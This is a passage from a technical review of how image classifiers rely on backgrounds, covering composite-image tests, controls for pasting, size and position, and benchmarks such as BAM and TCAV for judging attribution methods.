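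Those figures mix different cut-outs, and some cut-outs are easier to recognise than others. Bersch and colleagues therefore added a separate baseline for every background and every cut-out, so that the slope came from the same object on different backgrounds. The median slope shrank to −0.61 points per 100 ranks, and the average fall from nearest to farthest shrank to 9.9 points. All 35 slopes stayed clearly negative. About a third of the original slope was due to which objects happened to be where on the scale. A straight line with the median slope would fall by only about 6 points over the whole range, so the decline must be steeper in some parts than in others.

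The steady decline depends on how one defines distance. It reappeared when the distances came from networks that had learned their features without ImageNet labels, with a simple classifier trained on top, but not when they came from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, or from CLIP's representations of the label names. The decline therefore follows visual similarity as classifiers learn it, and a tester couldn't predict it from the meanings of the words alone. Most backgrounds lowered accuracy more as the distance grew, but a minority, more often rooms and other human surroundings than nature scenes, lowered it less.

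Six representative classifiers, shown only the backgrounds, named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 labels nearest to the right one, about ten times as many as random answers would give. For example, an inpainted branch is often enough to suggest a bird, though it may not reveal which kind.

### Object evidence that the final answer misses

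When a background causes a wrong answer, the network may have failed to detect the object, or it may have detected the object but given the background more weight. Bersch and colleagues examined this in the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which keeps separate activations for each image patch and for a class token that gathers information from all the patches. The network computes its answer from the class token. To see what each patch contained, they applied the final classification layer to its activations and noted the top-ranked label.

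In some of the wrong answers, many patches pointed to the right object. Bersch and colleagues call these cases "found but lost". The right label was among the top five of the final answer in 98.7% of them, usually in second place, compared with only 37% of the cases where few patches pointed to the object. Up to the second-to-last block of the network, the patches and the class token both moved towards the object. In the last block, the patches moved further towards it while the class token moved away.

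They then tried a rule that swaps the first and second answers when the two scores are close, the patches for the second answer form a compact cluster, and the two labels are not too similar. On 75,000 composites, it corrected 4,277 found-but-lost cases and made 456 correct answers wrong. Including other corrections, accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. They chose the rule's settings on the same composites, so the gain on new pictures may be smaller.

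These results show that information about the object can be read from the patches, but they do not prove that the network uses it. As distance grew, the largest increase was in cases where few patches had found the object, and found-but-lost cases do not explain most of the decline.

A patch that lies on the object may contain information about more than the object. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) traces how a background's influence spreads through a network. Its ImageNet-9 pairs show the same object, at the same size and position, on a background from the same class and on one from a random class. Such pairs make it possible to measure the ImageNet-9 gap on single images, as the amount by which the swap lowers the logit of the network's original answer. The main experiments do the same with Waterbirds and with UrbanCars, in which a car appears with a background and a second object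 that both usually match it.

For each pair, they ran the network on both pictures. They then repeated the run on the original picture, but at one layer they replaced the activations at all background positions with those from the swapped picture. If z is the logit of the original answer, the share of the background's effect that this undoes is

W = (z(original) − z(replaced)) / (z(original) − z(swapped)).

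Suppose swapping the background lowers the logit from 5 to 2. If the replacement lowers it to 2.3, W is 0.9, and almost all of the background's influence still passes through the background positions. If the replacement lowers it only to 4.7, W is 0.1, and most of the influence now passes through other positions.

W was high in the early layers of both a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, then fell. In 86% to 93% of the pairs, it dropped to 0.2 or less for at least three layers in a row, typically starting about 60% of the way through the network. Wang and Lu describe this as the classifier continuing to use a cue after its removal, but "removal" here refers only to the activations at the cue's original positions, which in Waterbirds are everything outside the bird. In the ResNet-50, which has no class token, most of the background's influence after the drop must be in the activations at the bird's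 positions.

This is partly expected, because each position in a later layer combines information from a large part of the picture. When Wang and Lu enlarged the replaced region to allow for this, W still fell, but later. They also kept only pairs in which the swap lowered the logit by at least 0.5, so the percentages describe how the background affects successive layers when it has an influence, not how often classifiers rely on it.

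In later layers, the activations at a patch on a bird may contain information about the water behind it, so editing the image is a safer test than reading or editing activations at background positions.

### Changes in the decision margin

In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) measured the margin, the difference between the logits of the two classes, to capture effects too small to change the answer. They studied three vision-language models, which match pictures with text, without training them further. Two were versions of CLIP, one trained by OpenAI and the other on the public LAION collection. The third was SigLIP, which has a different training objective.

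The test used the 5,794 birds of the Waterbirds test set. Sahoo and colleagues made four composites of each, 23,176 in total, with the bird always at the same size and position. They compared two kinds of swap. One changes the type of background, for example from a forest to a lake. The other stays within the type, from one forest to another, and measures how much the margin moves when only the particular scene changes. The ratio of the average absolute changes,

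average |change after a swap to the other type| / average |change after a swap within the type|,

would be 1 if the type made no difference.

| Model | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 1.67 | 1.63 to 1.72 |
| LAION's CLIP | 1.56 | 1.52 to 1.60 |
| SigLIP | 1.39 | 1.35 to 1.43 |

For all three models, the type of background clearly matters, but a new scene of the same type already produces a large part of the change. Sahoo and colleagues had required the ratio's interval to lie above 1.5, and SigLIP did not meet that criterion, though this doesn't mean its reliance is negligible. If changes within a type were normally distributed around zero and a change of type added a constant shift, a ratio of 1.39 would correspond to a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations, and 1.67 to about 1.2.

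As expected, moving a bird from the unusual type of background to the usual one raised accuracy, and moving it the other way lowered accuracy. Both results held in all 12 combinations of three models, two ways of naming the classes and two kinds of bird.

The ratios in the table come from descriptions that name the 200 species, which were then grouped into waterbirds and landbirds. OpenAI's CLIP had an overall accuracy of 84.5% on Waterbirds with the species names, but 70.6% with only the words "waterbird" and "landbird". The class names therefore explain some of CLIP's poor results on this dataset, as Roder and Schweighofer's low scores had already suggested, but the background still has an effect when the species names are used.

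A smaller margin matters even when the answer is right, because a system might answer only when the margin exceeds a threshold and pass the other pictures to a person. When Sahoo and colleagues set the threshold so that the models would answer about 80% of the pictures, the answer rate for the least-answered combination of bird and background was 13 to 22 points below the overall rate. Using the highest logit as the measure of confidence reduced this gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the error rate among the answered pictures by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

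### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What the tester compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 gap | Accuracy on same-class and random-class backgrounds | 6 to 14 points for ImageNet networks in 2020 |
| Hardest-pairing drop | Accuracy on random pairings and on the hardest pairing | 6.6 points, average of 14 classifiers |
| Distance slope | Accuracy of the same cut-out on nearer and farther backgrounds | −0.61 points per 100 ranks, median of 35 classifiers |
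| Margin ratio | Change in margin between types and within a type of background | 1.39 to 1.67 for three models |

Li's drop of 6.6 points on the hardest pairing and the ImageNet-9 gap have different baselines, so comparing them doesn't show that classifiers in 2026 rely on backgrounds about as much as the best ImageNet networks did in 2020. The ImageNet-9 gap is measured from favourable backgrounds, while Li's drop is measured from a random mixture that already contains many bad ones. Measured from the easiest pairing, on which the same classifiers reached 57.7%, Li's drop would have been 14.0 points. The two tests also differ in their objects, number of labels and way of pasting.

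Both accuracy measures also leave out any harm that a background does equally to all objects. Suppose each entry in Li's table were the sum of one number for the object and one for the background, e(f, b) = r(f) + c(b). Every pairing uses each object and each background once, so all pairings would have the same total and the drop would be zero, even if grass lowered accuracy by 30 points for every object. The ImageNet-9 gap also leaves out this harm, because both of its versions use backgrounds from all nine classes equally often. The distance slope does too once each background has its own baseline.

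These measures can leave out more of the accuracy loss than they include. Averaged over all 64 entries of Li's table, accuracy is 10.9 points lower than on grey, and on the hardest pairing it is 17.4 points lower. The choice of pairing therefore accounts for only 6.5 of the 17.4 points. Whether the other 10.9 points count as reliance depends on the question being asked. A classifier that misses both cars and cats on grass fails because of the background, but not because it associates grass with a particular object.

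The margin ratio has a different weakness, because it divides by the effect of ordinary scene changes. If a model's margin moves by 0.3 units when the background type changes and by 0.1 when the background changes within a type, its ratio is 3. A model whose margin moves by 3 and 2 units has a ratio of 1.5, although changing the type moves its margin ten times as far. The ratio measures how specifically a model responds to the type of background, so a tester should also report the two average changes.

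For a classifier that has to work in known surroundings, the table of objects by backgrounds is the most useful result because it shows which combinations fail. The hardest pairing reduces that table to one demanding test that is the same for every classifier. The distance slope is better for testing whether recognition gets steadily worse as surroundings become less typical, and the margin ratio is better for detecting reliance on the background in classifiers that still answer correctly. If the tester saves the logits for every object on every background, including several backgrounds of each type, one run provides the data for both accuracy comparisons and the margin ratio. The only other data needed for the slope is a distance for each combination.

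## Checking that pasting, size and position do not explain the result

A car pasted onto the sea differs from a photographed car in more than its background. It has a cut edge, it has been resized, and it may be smaller or further from the centre than cars usually are in photographs. If a classifier misses it, any of these differences could be the reason.

Most of the measures in the last section compare two composites, so any effect that pasting has equally on both cancels out. Pasting can distort the result when a tester compares pasted pictures with unpasted ones, or when its side effects are worse on some backgrounds than on others.

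### Pasting the object back onto its own photograph

The most direct control is the compositing check, which keeps the object's own background and changes only the pasting. Li ran it on the 800 cut-outs in each image set.

1. Scale the whole photograph until the object has the size it will have in the composites, and centre the object in the picture. This is the original image. Where the photograph doesn't reach the picture's edge, fill the gap with grey.
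2. Take the part of the photograph that the original image shows, and crop and resize it as if it were a new background.
3. Blend the object over it in its old place, using the same mask and formula as for every composite. This is the check image.
4. Run the classifier on both versions of all 800 pictures and count the correct answers.
5. Exclude the classifier if the two counts differ by more than 8, which is one percentage point.

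Of the 20 classifiers in the testing half, 18 passed on the first image set, 14 on the second and all 20 on the third. The results for three of the classifiers show how the check works and where it falls short.

| Classifier and image set | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoolFormer-S24, first | 15 | 22 | +7 | Passed |
| PoolFormer-S24, second | 9 | 26 | +17 | Excluded |
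| CAFormer-S36, first | 7 | 18 | +11 | Excluded |
| CAFormer-S36, second | 9 | 9 | 0 | Passed |
| DenseNet-121 Blur, first | 8 | 9 | +1 | Passed |
| DenseNet-121 Blur, second | 17 | 7 | −10 | Excluded |

The check limits only the net change, so gains and losses can cancel out. On the first image set, pasting changed PoolFormer-S24's answer on 53 of the 800 pictures, including changes from one wrong label to another, but the model still passed. A tester who wants to know how much pasting disturbs a classifier needs the first two columns as well as the third.

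All three classifiers passed on one set and failed on the other, probably partly by chance. If pasting changes whether a classifier gets 20 pictures right, and each is equally likely to change either way, the net change exceeds 8 about 4% of the time. With 37 such pictures, as for PoolFormer-S24 on the first set, the net change exceeds 8 about 19% of the time. A fixed limit of 8 therefore tends to exclude classifiers whose answers often change between right and wrong, even if pasting is equally likely to change them in either direction.

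The exclusions made little difference to Li's main result. The hardest pairing lowered accuracy on the second image set by 6.6 points for the 14 classifiers that passed and by 6.9 points for all 20.

### Cut edges

The compositing check can miss errors at the edges of a mask. If a mask includes a thin rim of lawn around a dog, the rim is invisible when the dog is pasted back onto the same lawn, but on snow it shows as a green line. A classifier can therefore pass the check and still react to such lines in the composites used for the actual test.

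Li tested this by changing the masks in two ways. Shrinking every mask by one pixel removes most of a thin rim, and the drop on the hardest pairing went from 6.6 to 6.8 points. Blurring the masks softens the edge but lets through a little more of the original surroundings, and the drop went from 6.5 to 6.2 points, measured with all 20 classifiers and relative to the average over all 64 combinations. Neither difference in the drop was distinguishable from zero.

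Bersch and colleagues measured the edges instead of altering them. They rebuilt 30,000 composites and recorded how much brightness and colour differed across each object's outline, relative to the same region of the empty background. They then added these measurements to the regression of accuracy on the distance between object and background. The median slope barely changed, from −0.585 to −0.583 points per 100 ranks, so edge contrast doesn't explain why accuracy falls with distance.

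Those classifiers had never trained on composites. A network that has trained on them can learn to use the edge of a pasted object as a clue. Every picture in BAM's balanced set contains a pasted object, so an edge may help the network find the object but doesn't indicate which label is correct. In the bathroom and shower experiment by Goyal and colleagues, only some rooms had anything pasted into them. A cut edge therefore predicted the room exactly as well as the object did, and the experiment measured their combined effect. Pasting a neutral patch into the remaining rooms, such as a piece of another room of the same kind, would separate the two effects. Varying the blending from picture to picture would also make any single type of edge less useful to the network.

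### Small and off-centre objects

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured how an object's size and position change the effect of swapping its background. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and filled the holes by inpainting. They resized each object to a square of 56, 84 or 112 pixels and pasted it in the centre or the top right corner of a 224-pixel picture. The background was either the object's own or a random one. These combinations give twelve kinds of picture, with 50 test images of each kind per class.

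The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, the best of the five classifiers they compared on all twelve kinds. It reached 85.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Object size | Share of picture | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 6% | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| 84 pixels | 14% | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
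| 112 pixels | 25% | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |

For centred objects, the random background lowered accuracy by 39.5 points at the smallest size and 12.4 at the largest. Across the five classifiers, the drop was 34 to 45 points at the smallest size and 12 to 27 at the largest. A classifier's measured reliance on the background therefore depends on how large the tester makes the objects, and most testers make them small. In ImageNet the box around an object fills about half of the picture on average, compared with at most 36% in Li's composites and 25% in BAM.

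Position mattered less than size. Moving the object to the corner lowered ConvNeXt-Base's score by 3 to 10 points, while halving the object's side length lowered it by 20 to 47. The effect of position also depends on how a network was trained, so a tester can't apply a correction for position from one classifier to another. A ResNet-50 trained with a basic recipe scored 46.6% on the largest objects on random backgrounds, both in the centre and in the corner. A ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe that alters the training images more heavily scored 45.1% in the centre and 36.4% in the corner.

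The cut-outs in this study were whole rectangles, so each carried some of its original surroundings onto the new background. Fatima and colleagues also tried cutting along the outline with an automatic segmentation tool. This lowered ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy on the largest centred objects by 12 points on their own backgrounds and by 25 points on random ones. They attribute the lower scores to poor masks for small and thin objects such as insects. Another likely reason is the loss of the original surroundings, which would matter most when the rest of the background is wrong. If so, the table understates the effect of the background.

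Blur alone does not explain the low accuracy on the smallest objects. After Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of all twelve kinds of picture, its accuracy on the smallest centred objects with random backgrounds rose from 11.8% to 54.6%. The accuracy lost to the random background at that size fell from 34 points to 8. The training both familiarised the network with pasted pictures and taught it that the background is useless, so either could explain the gain. A version fine-tuned only on larger objects with their own backgrounds did worst on the small and medium objects with random backgrounds, so familiarity with pasted pictures was not enough.

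Size and background interact so strongly that snow would look harmful if the objects on snow happened to be smaller than those on grass. Li prevented this by fixing both size and position. Bersch and colleagues let them vary at random, then checked whether they correlated with distance. None of the 18 properties they recorded, including position, size and outline complexity, had a correlation with distance above 0.027. The size of the object's box had the largest estimated contribution, at 0.4 points of the 14.5-point fall in accuracy. Adjusting for 11 measures of position and size made the median slope slightly steeper, at −0.98 points per 100 ranks.

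Yang and Kim repeated part of their BAM study with objects of different sizes and in different positions. They found that their scores for explanation methods were robust to both changes. They don't report how the classifiers' accuracy varied with size or position, so this test supports their scoring of the methods more than it supports their removal test.

### Filled holes and blank areas

Removing an object leaves a hole, and whatever fills it can mislead in several ways.

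An inpainted patch can contain traces of the removed object. Fatima and colleagues widened each mask before filling the hole, so that leftover pixels along the object's edge wouldn't spread into the fill. Classifiers could still often predict the missing object. If a classifier predicts "snorkel" after the snorkel is removed from a picture of open water, it could be relying on the water or on a snorkel-shaped smear in the fill. A tester could compare its predictions with those for real photographs of open water without snorkels. If the classifier predicts "snorkel" equally often for both, the water is enough to explain the result.

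A second copy of the object may also remain in the picture, because inpainting removes only what the annotators marked. Fatima and colleagues compared ImageNet's boxes with those from a detection network. The average overlap was 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was below 0.8 for 139 of the 1,000 classes.

The outline of a blanked area can reveal what the object was. This may be why the *Noise or Signal* network trained only on objects over black did better than chance on pictures without objects. One test is to cover each object with the silhouette of an object from another class. If the classifier starts to name that other class, it is using the outline.

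A plain fill can itself lower accuracy if it is unlike anything in the training data. Yang and Kim make this point about tests that delete parts of an image, and add that retraining the network on such images doesn't help, because it produces a different network. In their removal test, the object classifier did slightly better with a grey fill, so the grey can't have hurt it much.

Bersch and colleagues replaced the background with black, white or noise fills. Averaged over the three fills, six representative classifiers scored 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. Because the fills gave similar results, one odd colour is unlikely to explain the loss. But all three versions had the same sharp cut around the object, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss came from the missing background and how much from the cut.

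A fill can also favour one label. If Li's classifiers responded to flat grey as they do to an overcast sky, it would help them recognise airplanes, and every other background would seem to lower accuracy on airplanes more than it does. Running the classifier on the fill with no object would reveal this bias. The bias doesn't affect Li's choice of the hardest pairing, because each object's accuracy on grey enters the total for every pairing in the same way.

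### Two photographs of the same kind of place

Replacing a forest with a lake changes the type of background, but the new photograph may also be darker or more cluttered. The same-type swaps that Sahoo and colleagues used as their baseline measure the effect of changing the photograph but not the type.

The same-type swap also controls for much of the effect of pasting, since both kinds of swap use the same cut-out at the same size and position. The pasting also seems to have been about equally disruptive in both. Sahoo and colleagues recorded the average of the two class logits, which measures how well the picture matches either description. Changing the background type moved this average only 1.04 to 1.09 times as far as changing the scene within the type. If pictures with the other type of background had looked much more artificial, the average would probably have moved more.

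Some differences between backgrounds remain. For example, a white gull stands out more against a dark forest than against a pale lake. Sahoo and colleagues caution that traces of compositing and differences between scenes limit causal conclusions. Bersch and colleagues similarly say that, in their data, they can't fully separate how well an object and a scene match visually from how closely they are related.

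When accuracies are averaged over many photographs, a tester can redraw which background photograph each object is matched with. Li gave each object a new photograph of the same background type, and the accuracy drop on the hardest pairing went from 6.5 to 7.0 points, a change well within the uncertainty.

### Resampling photographs

Composites that share photographs are not independent, so Li resampled the photographs rather than the composites. For each object label, Li drew 100 cut-outs at random, with replacement, from the 100 available, and did the same for the backgrounds. Li then weighted each composite by multiplying the number of times its cut-out was drawn by the number of times its background was drawn. For example, if a car was drawn twice and a photograph of the sea three times, their composite counted six times. The middle 90% of the resulting drops ran from 4.2 to 8.8 points.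 This range reflects variation in the choice of photographs but not in the choice of classifiers, which stayed the same throughout.

Sahoo and colleagues resampled birds, because each bird appears in four composites. Their intervals therefore account for the choice of birds but not the choice of backgrounds, and would be too narrow if many of the birds shared a few background photographs.

### Choosing and measuring on the same images

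A search for the worst case tends to make it look worse than it is. Suppose 200 pairings were all equally hard, and each measured accuracy had an independent random error of 1.3 points. The lowest measured accuracy would be about 3.6 points below the true value on average. Li's search covered far more pairings. Their errors are not independent, because pairings share composites, but the same kind of bias applies.

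Li used a stricter lower bound to correct for the search on the first image set. In each resample, Li found the pairing whose drop had shrunk the most from its original value. This largest shrinkage was at most 6.1 points in 95% of the resamples. Subtracting 6.1 from the measured drop of 7.4 gives a lower bound of 1.3 points. The bound is 5.2 points if the search is ignored.

Li simulated 240 studies with a known true drop to see how much the correction matters. A 95% lower bound should lie below the true drop in about 228 of them. The bound that ignored the search did so in only 41, while the corrected bound did so in all 240, so the corrected bound is reliable but conservative.

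The bias grows when the search can choose from more pairings of cut-outs and backgrounds. Li also used a search to match each of the 800 cut-outs with its own background photograph, instead of assigning one type of background to each label.

| Search | Drop on the photographs searched | Drop on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Background type for each object label | 6.6 points | 6.6 points |
| Background photograph for each cut-out | 11.8 points | 2.8 points |

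Both rows use the same 14 classifiers, none of which took part in the search. The finer search found matches that were hard for other classifiers too, but most of the difficulty was specific to those photographs. Applying the same list of matches to new photographs kept only the difficulty that came from the labels. Measuring on new photographs is simpler than correcting the bound, and it also shows how much of the effect carries over.

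### Symptoms, causes and controls

| Symptom | Likely cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Answers change when the object returns to its own photograph | Cutting, blending or resizing | Compositing check, with gains and losses counted separately |
| The result changes when the masks shrink or soften | A rim of old surroundings, or a visible edge | Test several masks and adjust for edge contrast |
| The background matters much more for small or off-centre objects | Unusual size or position | Fix both, or vary them at random, record them and adjust |
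| The classifier names an object that is no longer there | Honest context, traces of inpainting or a telling outline | Real scenes without the object, and silhouettes from other classes |
| Accuracy on the object alone depends on the fill | A fill that is unfamiliar or favours one label | Black, white and noise fills, and the fill with no object |
| Swapping one forest for another changes the output almost as much as swapping it for a lake | Differences between single photographs | Same-type swaps and many photographs of each type |
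| The uncertainty is very small although there are few source photographs | Composites that share photographs | Resample the photographs |
| The effect shrinks on new photographs | A search that fitted the first ones | Choose on one set of photographs and measure on another |

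## Using classifiers of known reliance to judge explanation methods

An attribution method scores how much each pixel or region contributed to a prediction, and usually shows the scores as a heat map over the picture. To tell whether a map is right, a tester has to know beforehand what the network relies on. Otherwise, a map that highlights the dog when the network answers "dog" could look convincing even if the method merely traces the dog's sharp outlines and would draw the same map for a network that ignored dogs.

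BAM's scene classifier recognises scenes about as well without the pasted object as with it, so an explanation that gives the object as the main reason for the answer "bedroom" is wrong. Yang and Kim built BAM to count such errors, which they call false positives.

The removal test shows that the object matters much more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier, but it doesn't show how much each pixel matters. The object has some effect even on the scene classifier, which became more confident on most images when the object was removed. Yang and Kim therefore score methods only on differences between maps.

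Most of the methods they tested use gradients, which measure how fast a network's output would change if its input changed slightly.

| Method | How it scores a pixel |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The gradient of the label's logit with respect to the pixel |
| SmoothGrad | The average gradient over several noisy copies of the picture |
| Gradient times input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's own value |
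| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up while a blank picture gradually turns into the real one, multiplied by how much the pixel changed |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative signals set to zero at each layer on the way back |
| Grad-CAM | The last convolutional layer's feature maps, weighted by their gradients and enlarged to the size of the picture |

### BAM's three scores

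Yang and Kim rescale every map to values between 0 and 1. For a network f, an image x and a region c, such as the pixels of a pasted backpack, the region's attribution is

g(f, x) = (sum of the map's values inside c) / (number of pixels in c).

G(f) is the average of g over only the images that the network labels correctly, so that the network's mistakes don't count against the explanation method.

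The **model contrast score** compares two networks on the same images:

MCS = G(object classifier) − G(scene classifier).

If a method gives the pasted objects an average of 0.30 for the object classifier and 0.10 for the scene classifier, its score is the difference, 0.20. If it produces the same maps for both classifiers, its score is 0. Without the subtraction, a useless method that scored every pixel at 0 would appear to have no false positives.

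The **input dependence rate** needs only the scene classifier. It compares the same patch of the picture with and without the object:

IDR = share of images for which g(f, with object) < g(f, without object).

Suppose an explanation method gives a patch a score of 0.12 when it shows a backpack and 0.20 when it shows the bed underneath. The method has correctly given the backpack less weight, so the image counts as a success. If this happens on 80 of 100 images, the rate is 80%, and the other 20% are false positives. Random maps would score about 50%.

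The assumption is that the covered scenery helps the scene classifier more than the object does. That is reasonable on average, but a backpack may cover a blank piece of wall that helps very little, so even a perfect method might score below 100%.

The **input independence rate** works with any classifier. Yang and Kim start with the pixels of a dog and adjust them until adding the dog barely changes the network's output. If δ is the added pattern, they minimise

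‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ − η‖δ‖ + R.

The first term keeps the logits the same, the second stops the pattern from shrinking to nothing, and R keeps the pixel values valid and the changes inside the dog's outline. In one example, the logits moved by 0.2, compared with an overall size of 31.9, and the pattern still looked like a dog. The score is then

IIR = share of images for which |g(f, x + δ) − g(f, x)| / g(f, x) < t.

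Yang and Kim set t to 10% because they could see changes larger than this in some of the maps. If the region's attribution rises from 0.20 to 0.21 when the dog appears, the change is 5% and the method passes. If it rises to 0.30, the change is 50% and the method fails.

Failing this test doesn't prove that an explanation method is inaccurate. An unchanged output shows that the dog as a whole has no effect, but its head might raise a logit that its legs lower by the same amount. Because Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions, an accurate method could then highlight the head and fail.

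### Which methods did best

In the 2019 tests, Grad-CAM and plain gradients had the highest input dependence rates and so the fewest false positives. They also did best on input independence. Most of the other methods gave the dog's region much higher attributions in over 80% of the images, although the dog did not affect the output. One likely reason is that integrated gradients and gradient times input multiply by pixel values, so a clearly visible dog can raise the attribution by itself. Yang and Kim therefore question the common practice of multiplying maps by the image.

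The methods ranked differently on model contrast. TCAV, which scores whole concepts instead of pixels, came first, closely followed by Grad-CAM. Plain gradients did poorly because their maps differed little between the object classifier and the scene classifier. SmoothGrad, which averages those gradients, did better.

Yang and Kim repeated the contrast test with the networks from their dog series, in which one to ten scene classes contained a dog. TCAV and Grad-CAM scores followed the drop in accuracy caused by removing the dog. The other methods' scores changed much less, and guided backpropagation kept tracing the dog's edges whatever the network had learned. The accuracy drop changed mostly between six and seven classes, so this test mostly shows whether a method can separate networks that rely on the dog from networks that hardly do, and is a poor test of finer differences.

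Li, Bai and colleagues later computed two of the scores on their enlarged version of BAM. They also tested contrastive excitation backpropagation (CEBP), which passes a signal back through positive weights only and then subtracts the map for "not this label". The first four numeric columns below are for a ResNet-50. The ratio divides the object's attribution in the object classifier by its attribution in the scene classifier. Li, Bai and colleagues define input dependence the opposite way from Yang and Kim, so the table converts their figures to Yang and Kim's definition, in which higher is better.

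| Method | Object classifier | Scene classifier | Model contrast | Ratio | Input dependence, ResNet-50 | Input dependence, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.071 | 4.7 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 1.9 | 79.9% | 97.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.046 | 2.6 | 88.8% | 87.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.754 | 0.261 | 0.492 | 2.9 | 91.0% | 80.4% |
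| CEBP | 0.293 | 0.025 | 0.268 | 11.7 | 79.7% | 71.7% |

Grad-CAM has by far the highest model contrast, mainly because all its values are high. Its attribution for the irrelevant object in the scene classifier is about nine times that of any other method. It ranks third by ratio, behind CEBP and plain gradients.

To correct for scale, Li, Bai and colleagues also compared the share of each map's total attribution that falls on the object. Grad-CAM ranked last on the ResNet-50, whose last convolutional layer is only a 7-by-7 grid, so the highlighted area spills over the object's edges. It ranked second on VGG16, which has a 14-by-14 grid.

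Plain gradients succeeded most consistently across the two studies, at least for input dependence. Guided backpropagation failed most clearly, because its maps hardly depend on the label and so can't explain why the network chose it. On ordinary photographs, Li, Bai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between its maps for a network's most likely and least likely labels, compared with 0.01 for Grad-CAM.

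The rest of the ranking changed from one network to another, and Li, Bai and colleagues also saw it change when they trained the same network design with different settings. They doubt that rankings from BAM carry over to other data. A tester choosing among these methods for a particular network would do better to fine-tune that network on composites and score the methods on it.

### Concept activation vectors

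A heat map covers one picture. TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, instead asks whether a concept such as "dog" matters for a whole class. It works in three steps:

1. Collect pictures with the concept and pictures without it, and record the activations they produce in one layer of the network.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction at right angles to its boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v.
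3. For each picture of the class, compute the slope of the class's output in the direction v, which is ∇h(a) · v for activations a. The TCAV score is the share of pictures with a positive slope.

If the slope is positive for 72 of 100 bathroom images, the score is 0.72. To guard against chance results, users repeat the procedure with several sets of pictures and compare the scores with those of random vectors.

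TCAV's last step is weak because it counts the signs of the slopes and ignores their sizes. For example, a layer might have only two activations, one for a bar's orientation and one for its colour, and the network's logit for "vertical" might be 5 times the orientation value, so that colour has no effect. The vector for colour comes from a limited set of pictures, so it will be slightly off, for example (0.02, 1.00) instead of (0, 1). The logit's slope along that vector is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1, the maximum. Another set of pictures might give the vector (−0.02, 1.00) and a score of 0.

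Schrouff and colleagues observed this flipping in real networks. On balanced coloured bars, the score for an irrelevant concept was usually close to 0 or 1 instead of the 0.5 they expected. TCAV's significance test also gave a significant result for colour in two of the three layers of a network that did not use it.

Confounded pictures make the error larger and more consistent. If most green bars are vertical, a vector meant to represent "green" will also point partly towards "vertical". This probably happened when Goyal and colleagues gave 90% of the bars in each class the same colour. The TCAV score for colour was 1.0, although the true effect was zero.

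They also computed TCAV scores for the object that they had pasted into bathrooms and showers.

| Bathrooms / showers with the object | True causal concept effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.723 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.944 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.988 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 1.000 |

The true effect is an average change in probability and the TCAV score is a share of pictures, so the gap between 0.13 and 0.723 isn't an error of 0.59. TCAV puts the four networks in the right order, but its scores can't show how much the object matters. The true effect nearly doubles between the second row and the third, while the TCAV score rises by only 0.044. On the coloured bars, TCAV also got the order wrong, giving 1.0 to a network with no colour effect and 0.96 to one with an effect of 0.47.

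### Adding up the slope instead of counting signs

Schrouff and colleagues combined TCAV with integrated gradients. They start from a baseline, a set of activations a′ that stands for "no information", and follow the straight line from there to the picture's real activations a. Their score, integrated conceptual sensitivity, is

ICS = (a − a′) · v × (average slope in the direction v along the line).

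It multiplies how far the activations moved in the concept's direction by the slope of the output along the way. A tiny slope now gives a tiny score, whatever its sign. Averaging the scores over many pictures gives a score for the whole class.

For the last layer of a network with two labels, and a baseline at which the network is undecided, the formula reduces to

ICS = cos²(v, w) × (p − 0.5),

where w is the layer's weight vector and p is the predicted probability. In the example of the tilted colour vector, the cosine is 0.02, so for a confident prediction the score is 0.0004 × 0.5 = 0.0002. For orientation, the cosine is 1 and the score is 0.5. Schrouff and colleagues measured almost the same on the real bars, with scores near 0 for colour and near 0.5 or −0.5 for orientation.

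The squared cosine gives a low score to a concept that the network does use if the concept's vector is badly estimated. With a cosine of 0.3, for example, the score falls to 0.045. This matters in large networks, where a layer has many more activations than the user has pictures. When Schrouff and colleagues cut the number of pictures per activation from 30 to 0.1 on the bars, the contrast between relevant and irrelevant concepts shrank from 45% to 15%.

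They then computed model contrast scores on BAM, which compare each concept's score in the network that should use it with its highest score for any label in the network that shouldn't. For the original TCAV, the ideal contrast is 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. For the integrated version, a higher contrast is better. The table shows medians for the last layer of the ResNet-50, with 95% intervals for the original TCAV.

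| Concept | Original TCAV | Integrated, concept subtracted | Integrated, black picture | Integrated, undecided network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Bird | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Dog | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Bamboo forest | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.89) | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Bedroom | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
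| Bowling alley | 0.06 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

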